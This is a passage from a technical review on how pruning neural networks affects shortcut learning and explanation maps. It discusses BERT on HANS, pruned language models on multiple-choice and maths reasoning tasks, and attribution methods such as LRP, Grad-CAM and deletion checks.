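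BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI. On HANS, it was right on about 98% of the pairs where the rules work and about 12% of those where they mislead. People recruited online also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so the misleading pairs are not inherently harder. BERT did very well on HANS after the researchers added 30,000 similar pairs to its training data, so it was able to learn the distinction, but few examples in MNLI required it.

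A single HANS score can be hard to interpret, because a model that always predicts entailment and a model that guesses at random both average 50%. The first gets 100% on the entailment half and 0% on the other. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinarily trained BERT models averaged 52.4%, but they were mostly predicting entailment rather than guessing. They got more than 97% of the entailment pairs right and less than 10% of each kind of misleading pair.

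### Pruned BERT on HANS

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, used HANS to test pruned versions of BERT. BERT has 109 million weights and is tiny by current standards, so their results are mainly of historical interest for anyone pruning a modern language model. They trained the model on MNLI for five passes through the data and removed the smallest weights along the way. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

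| Sparsity | MNLI | HANS | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 84.2 | 59.8 | 1 |
| 20% | 84.4 | 55.5 | 1.182 |
| 40% | 84.0 | 54.7 | 1.204 |
| 60% | 83.4 | 52.8 | 1.266 |
| 70% | 81.8 | 52.2 | 1.249 |

At 60% sparsity, MNLI accuracy was down 0.8 points and HANS accuracy was down 7.0, to just above the 50% chance level. More than half of the HANS drop was already present at 20% sparsity, where MNLI accuracy was slightly higher than before pruning. Removing whole attention heads had a similar effect. Three versions of BERT with 28 of its 144 heads removed scored 84.0–84.2% on MNLI but only 53.7–55.5% on HANS.

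Relative bias compares the gap between the two tests before and after pruning. Each gap is a share of the model's MNLI accuracy. For 60% sparsity:

dense gap = (84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2 = 0.290

pruned gap = (83.4 − 52.8) / 83.4 = 0.367

relative bias = 0.367 / 0.290 = 1.266

A value above 1 means that the gap has grown. But the measure works badly when pruning damages a model on both tests. A model that scored 60% on MNLI and at chance on HANS would have a relative bias of 0.58, so it would look less biased than the dense BERT. The table shows a mild version of this, with relative bias falling as sparsity rises from 60% to 70%, even though HANS accuracy also falls.

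The effect was much smaller on two other tasks: checking factual claims against evidence (FEVER) and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). At 60% sparsity, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.0 points on four test sets designed to defeat the usual shortcuts, and relative bias was 1.07 for FEVER and 1.06 for QQP. Three of these sets have only about 700 items, so a two-point fall on one of them means about 14 more errors.

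HANS scores also vary a lot between dense models. Dense BERT models scored about 55% in McCoy and colleagues' experiments, 59.8% in Du and colleagues' and 52.4% in *UNMASK*. This range is as wide as the drop Du and colleagues found after pruning, and they don't report the spread across their three runs. Their scores fell steadily from one sparsity to the next, so the drop is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is uncertain.

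Training time may explain part of both the variation and the drop. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI levels off early in training, while its accuracy on misleading HANS pairs starts to rise much later. Their dense BERT got 86.7% of subject–object swaps right ("The doctor advised the president" does not entail "The president advised the doctor"), whereas McCoy and colleagues' BERT got none right. Du and colleagues trained and pruned their models during the same five passes through the data, so pruning may have interrupted this late learning. They could have checked this by training the pruned models for longer.

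### Easy and hard questions

Du and colleagues also looked for shortcuts within MNLI. They used an existing division of its test questions into easy ones, which a model can often answer from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones. At 40% sparsity, accuracy was 91.0% on the easy questions and 74.9% on the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. At 85% sparsity, the gap was 22.7 points.

They conclude that pruned models overfit the easy questions and generalise poorly to the hard ones. The evidence is thin, because they don't give the dense model's gap and they describe training as unstable above 70% sparsity. The gap would probably grow even without a shortcut, because pruning changes answers with small margins first, and models usually have smaller margins on hard questions. If the pruned model had come to rely more on cues in the hypothesis, its accuracy on easy questions should have stayed the same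 or risen, but it fell, though by less than on hard questions.

### Telling shortcuts from a general decline

The two halves of HANS can show whether a lower score comes from greater reliance on word overlap or from a general loss of ability. Both pruned models in this invented example have the overall score that Du and colleagues measured at 60% sparsity:

| | Overlap gives the right answer | Overlap misleads | Overall |
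|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 98.0% | 21.6% | 59.8% |
| Pruned model that relies more on overlap | 99.0% | 6.6% | 52.8% |
| Pruned model that guesses more often | 78.0% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

A model that relies more on overlap predicts entailment more often, so it does worse on the misleading pairs and stays near 100% on the others. A model that guesses more often moves towards 50% on both halves, which can raise its score on the misleading pairs. Du and colleagues' main results include only the overall score, so they fit either explanation.

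Bhaskar and colleagues measured the halves separately after removing attention heads from a BERT model trained on MNLI. They left the remaining weights unchanged and searched for a set of heads that would keep the predictions close to the full model's. They ran the search with 12 random seeds at each pruning level. Their percentages are shares of the model's heads and feed-forward layers rather than of its weights, although the search removed only heads.

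With half of their components removed, all 12 pruned models scored within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on misleading pairs varied widely. On clauses that follow "if", accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. The pruned model that scored 50.2% on these clauses scored only 19.5% on subject–object swaps. Another scored 41.4% on the swaps but only 18.0% on the "if" clauses. A developer choosing among these models by MNLI accuracy could not have known which abilities had survived.

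After 70% of their components were removed, the pruned models still scored 74–76% on MNLI but got almost every kind of misleading pair wrong. They did slightly better than the full model on pairs where overlap gives the right answer. Guessing can't explain this pattern, which is what we would expect if the pruned models relied more on overlap.

Nine heads remained in all of the pruned models, including those that failed every misleading pair. Four of these heads connect words that occur in both sentences, so they seem to detect overlap. Removing three of the nine from the full model reduced its accuracy on subject–object swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%, but its MNLI accuracy by only 2.9 points. BERT therefore seems to learn to detect overlap first and later add heads that use this information to recognise exceptions. MNLI contains few exceptions, so a pruned model can lose those later heads and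 still do well on it.

On this account, BERT depends on the shortcut for more of its answers after pruning because it has lost the ability to override it, not because the shortcut has become stronger. "More reliance on shortcuts" and "loss of ability" then describe the same change, and only a uniform decline is ruled out.

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2, another small language model, with a less tidy result. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over 12 pruned models:

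| Components removed | MNLI | Overlap misleads: clause after "if" | Overlap is right: relative clause | Overlap is right: clause after "since" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 47.4 | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| 40% | 79.4 | 26.9 | 98.1 | 92.0 |
| 60% | 75.5 | 33.9 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

At up to 40% pruning, GPT-2, like BERT, loses accuracy mainly on pairs where overlap is misleading. Between 40% and 60%, its accuracy rises on those pairs and falls by about 12 points on the others, which looks more like a general decline. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may also have learned shortcuts that favour "contradiction", which would produce a similar pattern. They warn against applying their findings to much larger models.

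A shortage of weights doesn't fully explain the loss on HANS. At 40% sparsity, Du and colleagues raised HANS accuracy from 54.7% to 58.6%, almost the dense model's level, by changing only the training. They trained the pruned model mainly on the dense model's output probabilities, which they made less confident for easy examples. MNLI accuracy was 84.2%, the same as before pruning. Pruned models can even score much higher on HANS when researchers search for robust sparse networks. *A Win-win Deal* (2022) reports that some pruned BERT models found this way reach nearly 100%.

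### Taking away the answer options

Removing the options from a multiple-choice question can similarly show whether a correct answer depends on seeing them. Wen and colleagues did this in the comparison described earlier. Of the questions that the dense Qwen3-8B answered correctly both with and without options, the pruned model answered about 28% correctly only when it was given the options.

Guessing is unlikely to explain many of these cases. A model that had completely lost the answer would pick the right option a quarter of the time and a wrong one three times as often, so if guessing were common, about three times as many questions would be lost in both formats. Few were. The result also hardly changed, from 27.2% of questions to 26.5%, when the researchers used wrong options spelled similarly to the right answer.

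The higher starting point on multiple choice does not fully explain its smaller drop. With options, the dense model scored 90%, which is 65 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The pruned model lost 3.2 of those 65 points, a share of 0.05. The average share lost was 0.21 for answers without options, and 0.10 when the prompt included the options but the model had to write the answer itself.

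A list of options also shows the model what kind of answer to give. To separate this from the help of seeing the answer itself, Wen and colleagues varied the list and had the model write its answer. The figures appear to be for the dense model, whose accuracy without options was also 46.9%:

| Shown with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No options | 46.9% |
| Three wrong options | 42.2% |
| Four unrelated options | 32.1% |
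| The right answer and three wrong options | 75.8% |

Lists without the right answer made the model worse, so the benefit comes from including the right answer, not from the list's format.

### How far the lost answers had fallen

For the questions that the pruned model could answer only by selection, the right answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5, compared with 17 for questions that the dense model had already failed. Most of the newly lost answers were therefore near misses.

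Wen and colleagues tried to recover correct answers by sampling ten answers per question. Without answer options, the pruned model's top answer was wrong on 560 of 900 questions, and at least one of the ten samples was right on 30.2% of those 560. The dense model recovered about 19.5% of its own failures. Wen and colleagues take the difference as a sign that pruning creates a special kind of error that is unusually easy to recover. But the pruned model's failures include many questions that the dense model could answer, so they are easier on average and one would expect more of them to be recoverable.

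Adding one worked example to the prompt also helped, though unevenly. The last two columns show how many percentage points lower the pruned model scored than the dense one when answering without options:

| Language | Right only by selection after pruning | Loss without an example | Loss with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 | 1.0 |
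| Russian | 34% | 14.0 | 3.5 |

In English, only 12% of the questions became answerable by selection alone. The example may have reminded the model how to use the passage, or it may just have shown how briefly to answer, which could raise the score because the scoring checks for the exact wording of the reference answer. In Bengali, neither remedy helped much. Ten samples recovered only 12% of the failures, compared with 59% in Swahili, so more of the Bengali loss may be a real loss of ability.

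The researchers describe the lost answers as demoted rather than erased from the model. But every prompt included a passage containing the answer, so their experiment mainly tests whether the model can find the answer in a text and write it down, and it provides little evidence about what the model remembers.

### Why needing the options is not necessarily a shortcut

The list of options differs from a shortcut such as the copyright tag because it contains the right answer and makes the task easier for any model or person. Someone who can't recall a Portuguese explorer's name but recognises it in a list of four is not right for the wrong reasons. A pruned model that needs the options depends on the format, but this is harmless in an application that always supplies options, such as one that sorts letters into fixed categories.

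Multiple-choice questions can still contain shortcuts. For example, the right option might usually be the longest, or the only one that fits the grammar of the question. A researcher could test for this by showing the model only the options, without the passage or the question. A model that still chose correctly far more than a quarter of the time would be using something in the options. If pruning raised its accuracy on the options alone, or lowered its accuracy on the full questions but not on the options alone, that would suggest greater reliance on shortcuts. Wen and colleagues didn't run this test, so their result shows a dependence on format but doesn't establish whether shortcuts contribute to it.

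### Right answers after wrong steps

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) defines a reasoning model as one trained to write such steps and then an answer that earns a reward, for example by matching the known solution to a mathematics problem. Because this reward depends on the final answer, a model can earn it with faulty steps.

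In a problem where Ana buys four boxes of six eggs and breaks four eggs, the correct calculation is 4 × 6 − 4 = 20. A model might instead write "4 + 6 = 10, and 10 × 2 = 20". A benchmark that checks only the final number counts both solutions as correct. The second method would fail if Ana broke five eggs, so changing a number in the problem can expose the faulty method, just as reversing a sentence exposes reliance on word overlap.

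Studies of pruned models usually check only the final answer. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, where they tested a method that protects the attention heads whose removal most increases a model's errors on reasoning problems. With 20% of its weights removed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.8% on ARC Challenge using this method and 43.9% using Wanda. The unpruned model scored 81.1%. They acknowledge that a pruned model might reach a correct answer by a shortcut, or reason soundly and then fail to state the answer in the required form.

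The model had to write its answer on the last line in a fixed format, and some of their figures suggest that this requirement affected the scores. Mistral-7B-Instruct, pruned with Wanda, scored 34.0% on ARC Challenge at 10% sparsity but 44.7% at 50%. Removing five times as many weights is unlikely to have improved its reasoning. The score may have risen because the model followed the format more often.

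### Reasoning that reaches the answer but doesn't stop

*To Reason but Not to Stop* looks inside the written reasoning of pruned models, though still mainly for the final answer. Its researchers pruned models with 7 and 14 billion weights using SparseGPT and gave them MATH-500 problems that the dense versions had solved. All figures are in per cent:

| Model and sparsity | Right | Finished but wrong | Never finished | Right among finished |
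|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 50% | 91.7 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 95.3 |
| 7 billion, 60% | 77.8 | 5.4 | 16.8 | 93.5 |
| 14 billion, 50% | 89.2 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 91.4 |
| 14 billion, 60% | 74.3 | 9.3 | 16.4 | 88.9 |

As sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, almost all of the additional failures came from attempts that never finished. At 60%, about 40% of the unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, typically within the first 13% of the text. The models then kept checking or repeating themselves until they reached the 16,384-token limit.

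At 60% sparsity, the 7-billion-parameter model could still stop at the right point when given a correct solution. The researchers gave it the dense model's correct solutions to AIME-25, a set of 30 competition problems. At the point where the dense model had stopped reasoning, the pruned model also gave stopping a probability of about 96%. In its own text, however, the pruned model tended to get stuck repeating itself. A repetitive paragraph was followed by another 33% of the time, compared with 3% for the dense model. At 70% sparsity, the probability of stopping at the right point fell to about 4%, so heavier pruning damaged this ability as well.

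The researchers conclude that much of the lost accuracy comes from failing to stop rather than failing to reason. In support, they show that adjusting the model's internal activations to favour finishing raised both accuracy and the share of finished attempts. But accuracy among finished attempts may make the pruned models look better than they are, because they probably finish easier problems more often.

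The AIME-25 results also fit the conclusion less well. Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens cut the share of unfinished attempts by the 7-billion-parameter model at 50% sparsity from 42.5% to 12.5%. With four attempts per problem, that is 36 more finished attempts out of 120. Yet the higher limit produced at most three more correct solutions in any setting, so nearly all of the newly finished attempts must have been wrong. On these harder problems, failure to finish was mostly a sign that the model couldn't find the answer.

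### Whether the steps are valid

Finding the right answer in a model's reasoning doesn't establish that the reasoning is valid. *To Reason but Not to Stop* detected answers by searching for phrases such as "thus the answer". This method agreed with a separate language model's judgement on 96% of 250 attempts. But both checked only whether the answer was there, so a model that reached 20 eggs by the wrong calculation would pass.

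A limited search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that grades the individual reasoning steps of pruned language models. Sheth and colleagues lacked the computing budget for such a study, but they describe how it could check whether necessary steps are missing, whether each step follows from the one before, what kinds of errors occur and whether pruning changes the number of steps. A direct comparison would use problems that the dense and pruned models both answer correctly, with graders checking every step without knowing which model wrote it. If 95% of the dense model's correct answers had valid steps but only 80% of the pruned model's did, pruning would have made more answers right for the wrong reasons without changing accuracy on these problems.

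Valid steps might not have produced the answer either. For instance, a model could have memorised the solution to a well-known problem and written a correct derivation that had no influence on its final answer. A researcher could test this by changing "24 eggs" to "26 eggs" in the model's working and letting it continue. If it still answered 20, the answer probably didn't depend on that step, although a model that noticed and corrected the error would also answer 20. Running the test on both the dense and the pruned model would show whether pruning makes the answer depend less on the written steps. Tropeano and colleagues measure how faithful explanations are after pruning, but they use attribution maps of the input rather than written steps.

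## Comparing explanations before and after pruning

A cue test requires a researcher to choose a cue to test, but researchers often don't know which cues a pruned model might rely on. They can look for candidates by computing attribution maps for the dense and pruned models on the same input and seeing where the maps differ. The comparison needs care, because a map can change even when the model still relies on the same features, and two models that rely on spurious cues can have identical maps.

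### Making an attribution map

The simplest method uses gradients. For each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, the gradient is how fast the score of the predicted class would change if that value rose slightly.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides up the score itself. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution:

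R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) · R_j, with z_ij = a_i · w_ij

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i, w_ij is the weight connecting it to neuron j in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance already assigned to neuron j. Common variants of the rule emphasise positive contributions.

The two methods can give different results even for a single neuron. For example, a neuron with inputs 3, 1 and 0 and weights 2, 4 and 5 has a score of 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 10.

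| Input value | Weight | Gradient | LRP relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The third input ranks first by gradient and last by LRP. Both maps are correct because the gradient shows how the score would change if an input changed, while LRP shows how much each input contributed to the current score.

Now suppose Wanda removes the weight of 5 because the third input is nearly always close to zero. The weight contributed nothing to this score, so the score is still 10 and the LRP map is the same, but the third value in the gradient map falls from 5 to 0.

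Two other gradient methods are common in pruning research. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, then multiplies each average by the change in that input. In the example it gives 6, 4 and 0, like LRP. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each channel is a coarse grid that records where a certain feature appears:

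α_k = average of ∂y/∂A_k over all positions

map = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k )

A_k is the grid for channel k, y is the class score, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The software then stretches the result to the size of the image.

### Measuring how far two maps differ

Mantowksy, Mualla and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Pruning and Its Effects on Robustness*, use the ordinary correlation between the two maps, which they call the heatmap correlation coefficient:

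HCC = (1/n) · Σ (D − μ_D)(P − μ_P) / (σ_D · σ_P)

D and P are the values of the dense and pruned maps at each of n pixels, and μ and σ are each map's mean and standard deviation. A value of 1 means the maps have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Another measure, intersection over union (IoU), compares only the most important regions of the two maps. It is the area both regions share divided by the area that at least one covers. Khalid and colleagues use the top 20% of pixels. The top regions of two random maps would then share about 4% of the image and together cover about 36%, so an IoU of about 0.11 is no better than chance.

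In this invented example, a picture has five parts and the top region consists of the two highest-scoring ones:

| Part | Dense model | Pruned model A | Pruned model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Body | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Legs | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copyright tag | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| IoU with dense map | – | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Correlation with dense map | – | 0.95 | 0.58 |

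The dense model's top region is the head and body, while Model A's is the head and legs. The two regions share one part out of three, giving a low IoU of 1/3, but only because two parts with similar scores changed places. The maps are otherwise alike. Model B has a perfect IoU, even though the tag's importance has risen from 0 to 3. Someone who looked for shortcuts by checking only the top regions would miss this change, but it would show up in the correlation.

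### Finding suspect answers

A researcher can use these measures to search for answers that are still correct but may have different grounds:

1. Keep only the inputs that both models classify correctly. A map for a wrong answer can't show whether a right answer has different grounds.
2. Compute both maps with the same method and for the same class, then rank the inputs from the least similar pair of maps to the most similar.
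3. Look through the top of the list for regions that stand out only in the pruned model's map, especially if the same kind of region recurs.
4. Mask such a region in both models' input. As a control, mask an equally large region elsewhere in the picture.

The last step might produce these probabilities for "horse" (again invented):

| Masked region | Dense model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.93 |
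| Copyright tag | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Another corner | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Here the pruned model depends on the tag and the dense model doesn't. If masking the tag had barely affected either model, the difference between the maps would have wrongly suggested that the models rely on different cues. A region that repeatedly differs between the maps is then a candidate for a cue test on more pictures.

### Why similar maps don't clear a model

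The ranking identifies only answers that the network seems to reach for different reasons after pruning. If a pruned copy of the Fisher-vector horse classifier still relied on the copyright tag, the maps from before and after pruning would both highlight the tag, and the picture would come last in the ranking. Similar maps are therefore evidence that the pruned model is faithful to the original, but not that either model has good reasons for its answers.

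A map also shows where the evidence is, but not which features the model uses there. Two maps could both highlight a horse even if one model uses the horse's outline and the other uses its brown colour.

Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, trained a network with 24 hidden neurons to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, then removed 95% of its weights without retraining. The gradient map for a correctly classified digit looked much the same before and after pruning. Kumar concludes that the pruned network preserves the original's reasoning. The maps are consistent with that conclusion, but a few similar-looking maps are not enough to establish it.

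### What pruning does to maps of images

Researchers have found that explanation maps can improve, worsen or hardly change after pruning. In *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning* (2024), Tan removed only the least important neurons. This did not noticeably change prediction performance, but it left the explanations "dramatically corrupted". He concludes that most popular explanation methods are not robust enough to withstand even the simplest pruning.

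Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, also found distorted maps, but they blame the network. They suggest that a smaller network has to abandon its normal decision procedure and resort to shortcuts. They pruned VGG16, an image classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2012, retrained it and made Grad-CAM maps. They then checked how often the highest point of the map lay inside the object's outline, counting only correct predictions:

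| Version | Mean average precision (%) | Highest point inside the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 91.8 | 80.2 |
| 97% of weights removed | 87.4 | 75.4 |
| The same, trained to match the dense maps | 90.0 | 79.3 |
| 70% of channels removed | 83.8 | 75.3 |
| The same, trained to match the dense maps | 89.1 | 81.1 |

The drop of about five points is modest, and even the dense model's map misses the object a fifth of the time. Park and colleagues describe the distortion as a danger even when performance is unchanged, but both ordinarily pruned networks had lost several points of average precision. The researchers also selected correct predictions separately for each network, so the percentages are based on partly different sets of images. They didn't mask any regions to test whether the networks had started relying on shortcuts.

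One proposed remedy adds a penalty during retraining for differences between the dense and pruned networks' maps. This improved both accuracy and the maps. In a test on distilled networks, it also partly restored maps made with LRP, so the networks had not just learned to imitate Grad-CAM's output. But the penalty rewards similarity to the dense model, so if that model's map highlights a copyright tag instead of the horse in the image, the penalty would preserve that error.

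Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Less Is More*, asked people to judge the maps. They pruned the convolutional layers of VGG-16 in rounds, removing the smallest weights and retraining. The pictures came from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In one experiment, people saw two Grad-CAM maps of the same picture and chose the more reasonable one. The researchers report a slight preference for pruned models, but the largest average difference was 0.03 on a scale from −2 to +2. With 2,500 answers per comparison, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.02. The participants also hardly agreed with one another.

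A second experiment gives clearer results. People saw only the 10% of pixels that the map ranked highest and had to name the object:

| Sparsity of the convolutional layers | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Don't know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 85.8 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 86.4 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| 75% | 82.1 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| 87.5% | 81.2 | 5.4 | 13.4 |
| 97% | 81.3 | 4.5 | 14.2 |

The gain at 50% sparsity is small enough to be chance, but the loss of about four points at higher sparsity is probably real. The average also conceals opposite changes in individual classes. At 87.5% sparsity, recognition of dogs rose from 90% to 97%, while recognition of parachutes fell from 88% to 76%.

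In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) used the same ten classes with a smaller network, ResNet-18, which they pruned with Frankle and Carbin's cycle of training, pruning and resetting. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% from 0 to 70% sparsity. In the example pictures, the maps focused more sharply on the object at 10–30% sparsity, but background noise returned at 50% and above. *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that pruning also produced more focused maps for traffic-sign classifiers.

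In other experiments, the maps followed accuracy more closely. Mantowksy and colleagues removed filters from a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100 and compared maps made with a close relative of LRP. With two of their three methods, correlation fell steadily as they removed more filters. With the third, HRank, it stayed almost constant until 55% compression, where accuracy also began to fall substantially. By contrast, *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) found that in convolutional networks, the match between maps and object outlines stayed stable or improved as accuracy declined.

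Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. A map that becomes more focused on an object matches the object's outline better but resembles the dense network's map less. Retraining matters too. Tan pruned without retraining, according to Suwal and colleagues, whereas Park, Merkle, Suwal and their colleagues all retrained their networks.

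### Stability in medical images

Khalid and colleagues compared pruning methods on the X-ray and skin-lesion networks described earlier. They made Grad-CAM maps for 500 test images from each dataset and measured the IoU with the dense model's maps at sparsities up to 95%:

| Method | Similarity to the dense model's maps |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | Almost identical at low sparsity, then a sudden collapse |
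| SNIP | Gradual decline, with the most similar maps at extreme sparsity |
| GraSP, which keeps weights that preserve the flow of gradients | Immediate drop, then fairly stable |
| Random | Rapid fall to a low level |

They conclude that stability depends mainly on the pruning method, and they found no consistent difference between rare and common diseases. But a difference in training complicates these findings, as it does their accuracy results. The magnitude and random networks were pruned copies of the dense medical network, whereas the SNIP and GraSP networks were trained separately.

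Magnitude pruning may have done so well at low sparsity because its networks still had nearly all of the dense network's weights. Part of GraSP's immediate drop may be ordinary variation between training runs. A second dense network, trained from another seed, would have shown how much the maps vary without pruning. Liebenwein and colleagues included such a network in their pixel test, which makes their evidence of resemblance easier to interpret.

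The average IoU also covers every condition present in an image, including those the pruned network missed. Some of the decline therefore reflects lost accuracy rather than correct predictions made for new reasons.

### When a changed map means a changed reason

Tan and Park and colleagues saw maps change after pruning and drew opposite conclusions, one about the explanation methods and the other about the networks. A changed map alone can't show which conclusion is right, as the three-input example shows. Real networks behave similarly. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that removing about half of the neurons, chosen separately for each image, left the output unchanged. The full network's gradient map highlighted many background areas, and pruning made it concentrate on features that mattered more to the prediction.

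An explanation method can also fail when pruning damages the quantities it uses. Khalid and colleagues found that magnitude pruning to 95% sparsity left over 99% of the gradients used by Grad-CAM below 0.0001, compared with 28–66% in the dense networks. Many neurons in the same layer were still active. The researchers conclude that the maps broke more because gradients were lost than because features were lost.

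Smaller gradients alone can't explain the broken maps, because each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If all gradients became 100 times smaller, the final map would be the same, so the gradients must also have changed relative to one another. Average precision had also collapsed by that stage, so the broken maps are weak evidence about pruned models that still give correct answers.

### Deletion and randomisation checks

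A deletion check tests a map by removing the regions it ranks highest. If the model relies on those regions, its confidence should fall quickly. Khalid and colleagues mask an image in 20 steps and average the drop in probability relative to its starting value. If the probability starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in three steps, the relative drops are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and the score is 0.50. For SNIP and GraSP, this score stayed fairly stable at all sparsities, even as the maps became less similar to the dense model's. A pruned model's map can therefore differ from the dense model's and still mark regions that affect the pruned model's prediction.

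Suwal and colleagues' deletion checks show that a clearer map isn't necessarily more accurate. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with values based on their neighbours rather than blacking them out, because a black patch could disturb the network for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence. Maps made with integrated gradients looked cleanest at 10–30% sparsity but did best on the check at 50–70%, where they looked noisier.

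That result may mean that the noisier maps describe the heavily pruned networks better, or only that those networks are more fragile, so removing any pixels lowers their accuracy more. Deleting the same number of pixels at random would distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy fell just as fast, the high score would reflect fragility.

A randomisation check can reveal the opposite fault, a map that depends too little on the model. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. If it hardly changes, the method is probably highlighting edges or other features of the picture rather than showing what the network learned. Such a method would make every pruned model look stable. Merkle and colleagues chose Grad-CAM partly because it passes several sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues. *Smaller is Better* warns that several other methods fail such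 tests and that gradient methods can be sensitive to their settings.

### Maps of words in language models

Tropeano and colleagues also made attribution maps for their five language models (4 to 8 billion weights) as they removed up to 16 attention layers. They used LIME and Kernel SHAP, which leave out different combinations of words, record the model's confidence each time and estimate how much each word contributed. The combinations are random, so the researchers averaged the results over three seeds.

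Removing one layer from Mistral 7B left the most important words on ARC Easy almost the same. Removing more layers reduced the overlap with the unpruned model's most important words. Most other combinations of model and dataset followed this pattern.

They also ran two deletion checks. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when they delete the highest-ranked words, so a high value supports the map. Sufficiency is the fall when they keep only those words, so a low value supports it. The table shows LIME results for Llama-3 8B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions:

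| Attention layers removed | Accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 82.0 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 82.2 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 82.3 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 80.0 | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 80.7 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Removing one layer seems to ruin the map without changing accuracy. But the researchers removed layers cumulatively, so the model without four layers also lacks that layer, yet its map scores are nearly back to normal. Losing the layer therefore can't have made the model permanently harder to explain. The dip may be specific to that version of the model or a fault in the measurement, and repeating the whole run would help to tell which.

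Tropeano and colleagues point out the further problem that less confident models tend to score lower on both checks. If deleting words reduces one model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.50 and another's from 0.60 to 0.33, both lose about 44% of their confidence, but comprehensiveness is 0.40 for the first and 0.27 for the second. Khalid and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each drop by the starting probability.

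Agreement with human judgement changed less than the results of either check. Four people marked the words they considered relevant, and the maps matched their choices about as well after pruning as before. However, the annotators often disagreed with one another, and a map can highlight the words a person would use even if the model used others.

### Comparing features and circuits

Suwal and colleagues looked for changes inside the network using CRAFT, which cuts pictures of one class into patches, finds recurring patterns in the network's activations and measures how much each pattern affects the output. For parachutes, the dense network's most important pattern was a brightly coloured canopy against a clear sky. This pattern largely survived at 10–20% sparsity. From 30%, the patterns increasingly mixed parachutes with water, folds of fabric and unrelated textures. At 70%, most of them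 were mixed or irrelevant, although overall accuracy was within 0.2 points of the dense network's.

This is a stronger hint than a noisy map that the pruned networks based their predictions on different features. It also fits Merkle and colleagues' finding that participants struggled to recognise parachutes from the pruned networks' maps. However, Suwal and colleagues judged the patterns by eye and for only one class. Masking the background in parachute pictures would show whether the pruned networks depended on it more. Suwal and colleagues also cite Frankle and Bau, who found that the neurons of a heavily pruned ResNet-50 kept most of their human-recognisable concepts.

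In language models, researchers look for circuits, small sets of connected components that carry out a task. They often find a circuit by pruning everything the task doesn't seem to need. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) warns that a degenerate circuit can pass a simple task test, and that aggressive pruning often preserves the most probable token while flattening the rest of the distribution. A small circuit that gives the right answer is therefore weak evidence that the dense model reached that answer in the same way.

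Circuits are easier to understand in models that are sparse from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights fixed at zero. They found circuits whose parts often correspond to natural concepts, though the models were somewhat less capable. This result doesn't imply that pruning a trained dense model makes it easier to understand, because its circuits formed without that constraint.

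Researchers could compare the models directly by identifying the components that a dense model needs for a task, then disabling the matching ones in the pruned model to see whether its answers depend on them as much. Bhaskar and colleagues came close to this by taking attention heads that survived in every pruned version of BERT and removing them from the full model.

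## Pruning used to remove shortcuts

If a network's shortcut depends on particular units, removing them can lead the network to base its answers on more relevant features. A horse classifier without the units that detect the copyright tag would have to recognise horses by other features. Those units are hard to find because the people who prune a network often have no examples of the shortcut and may not know it exists.

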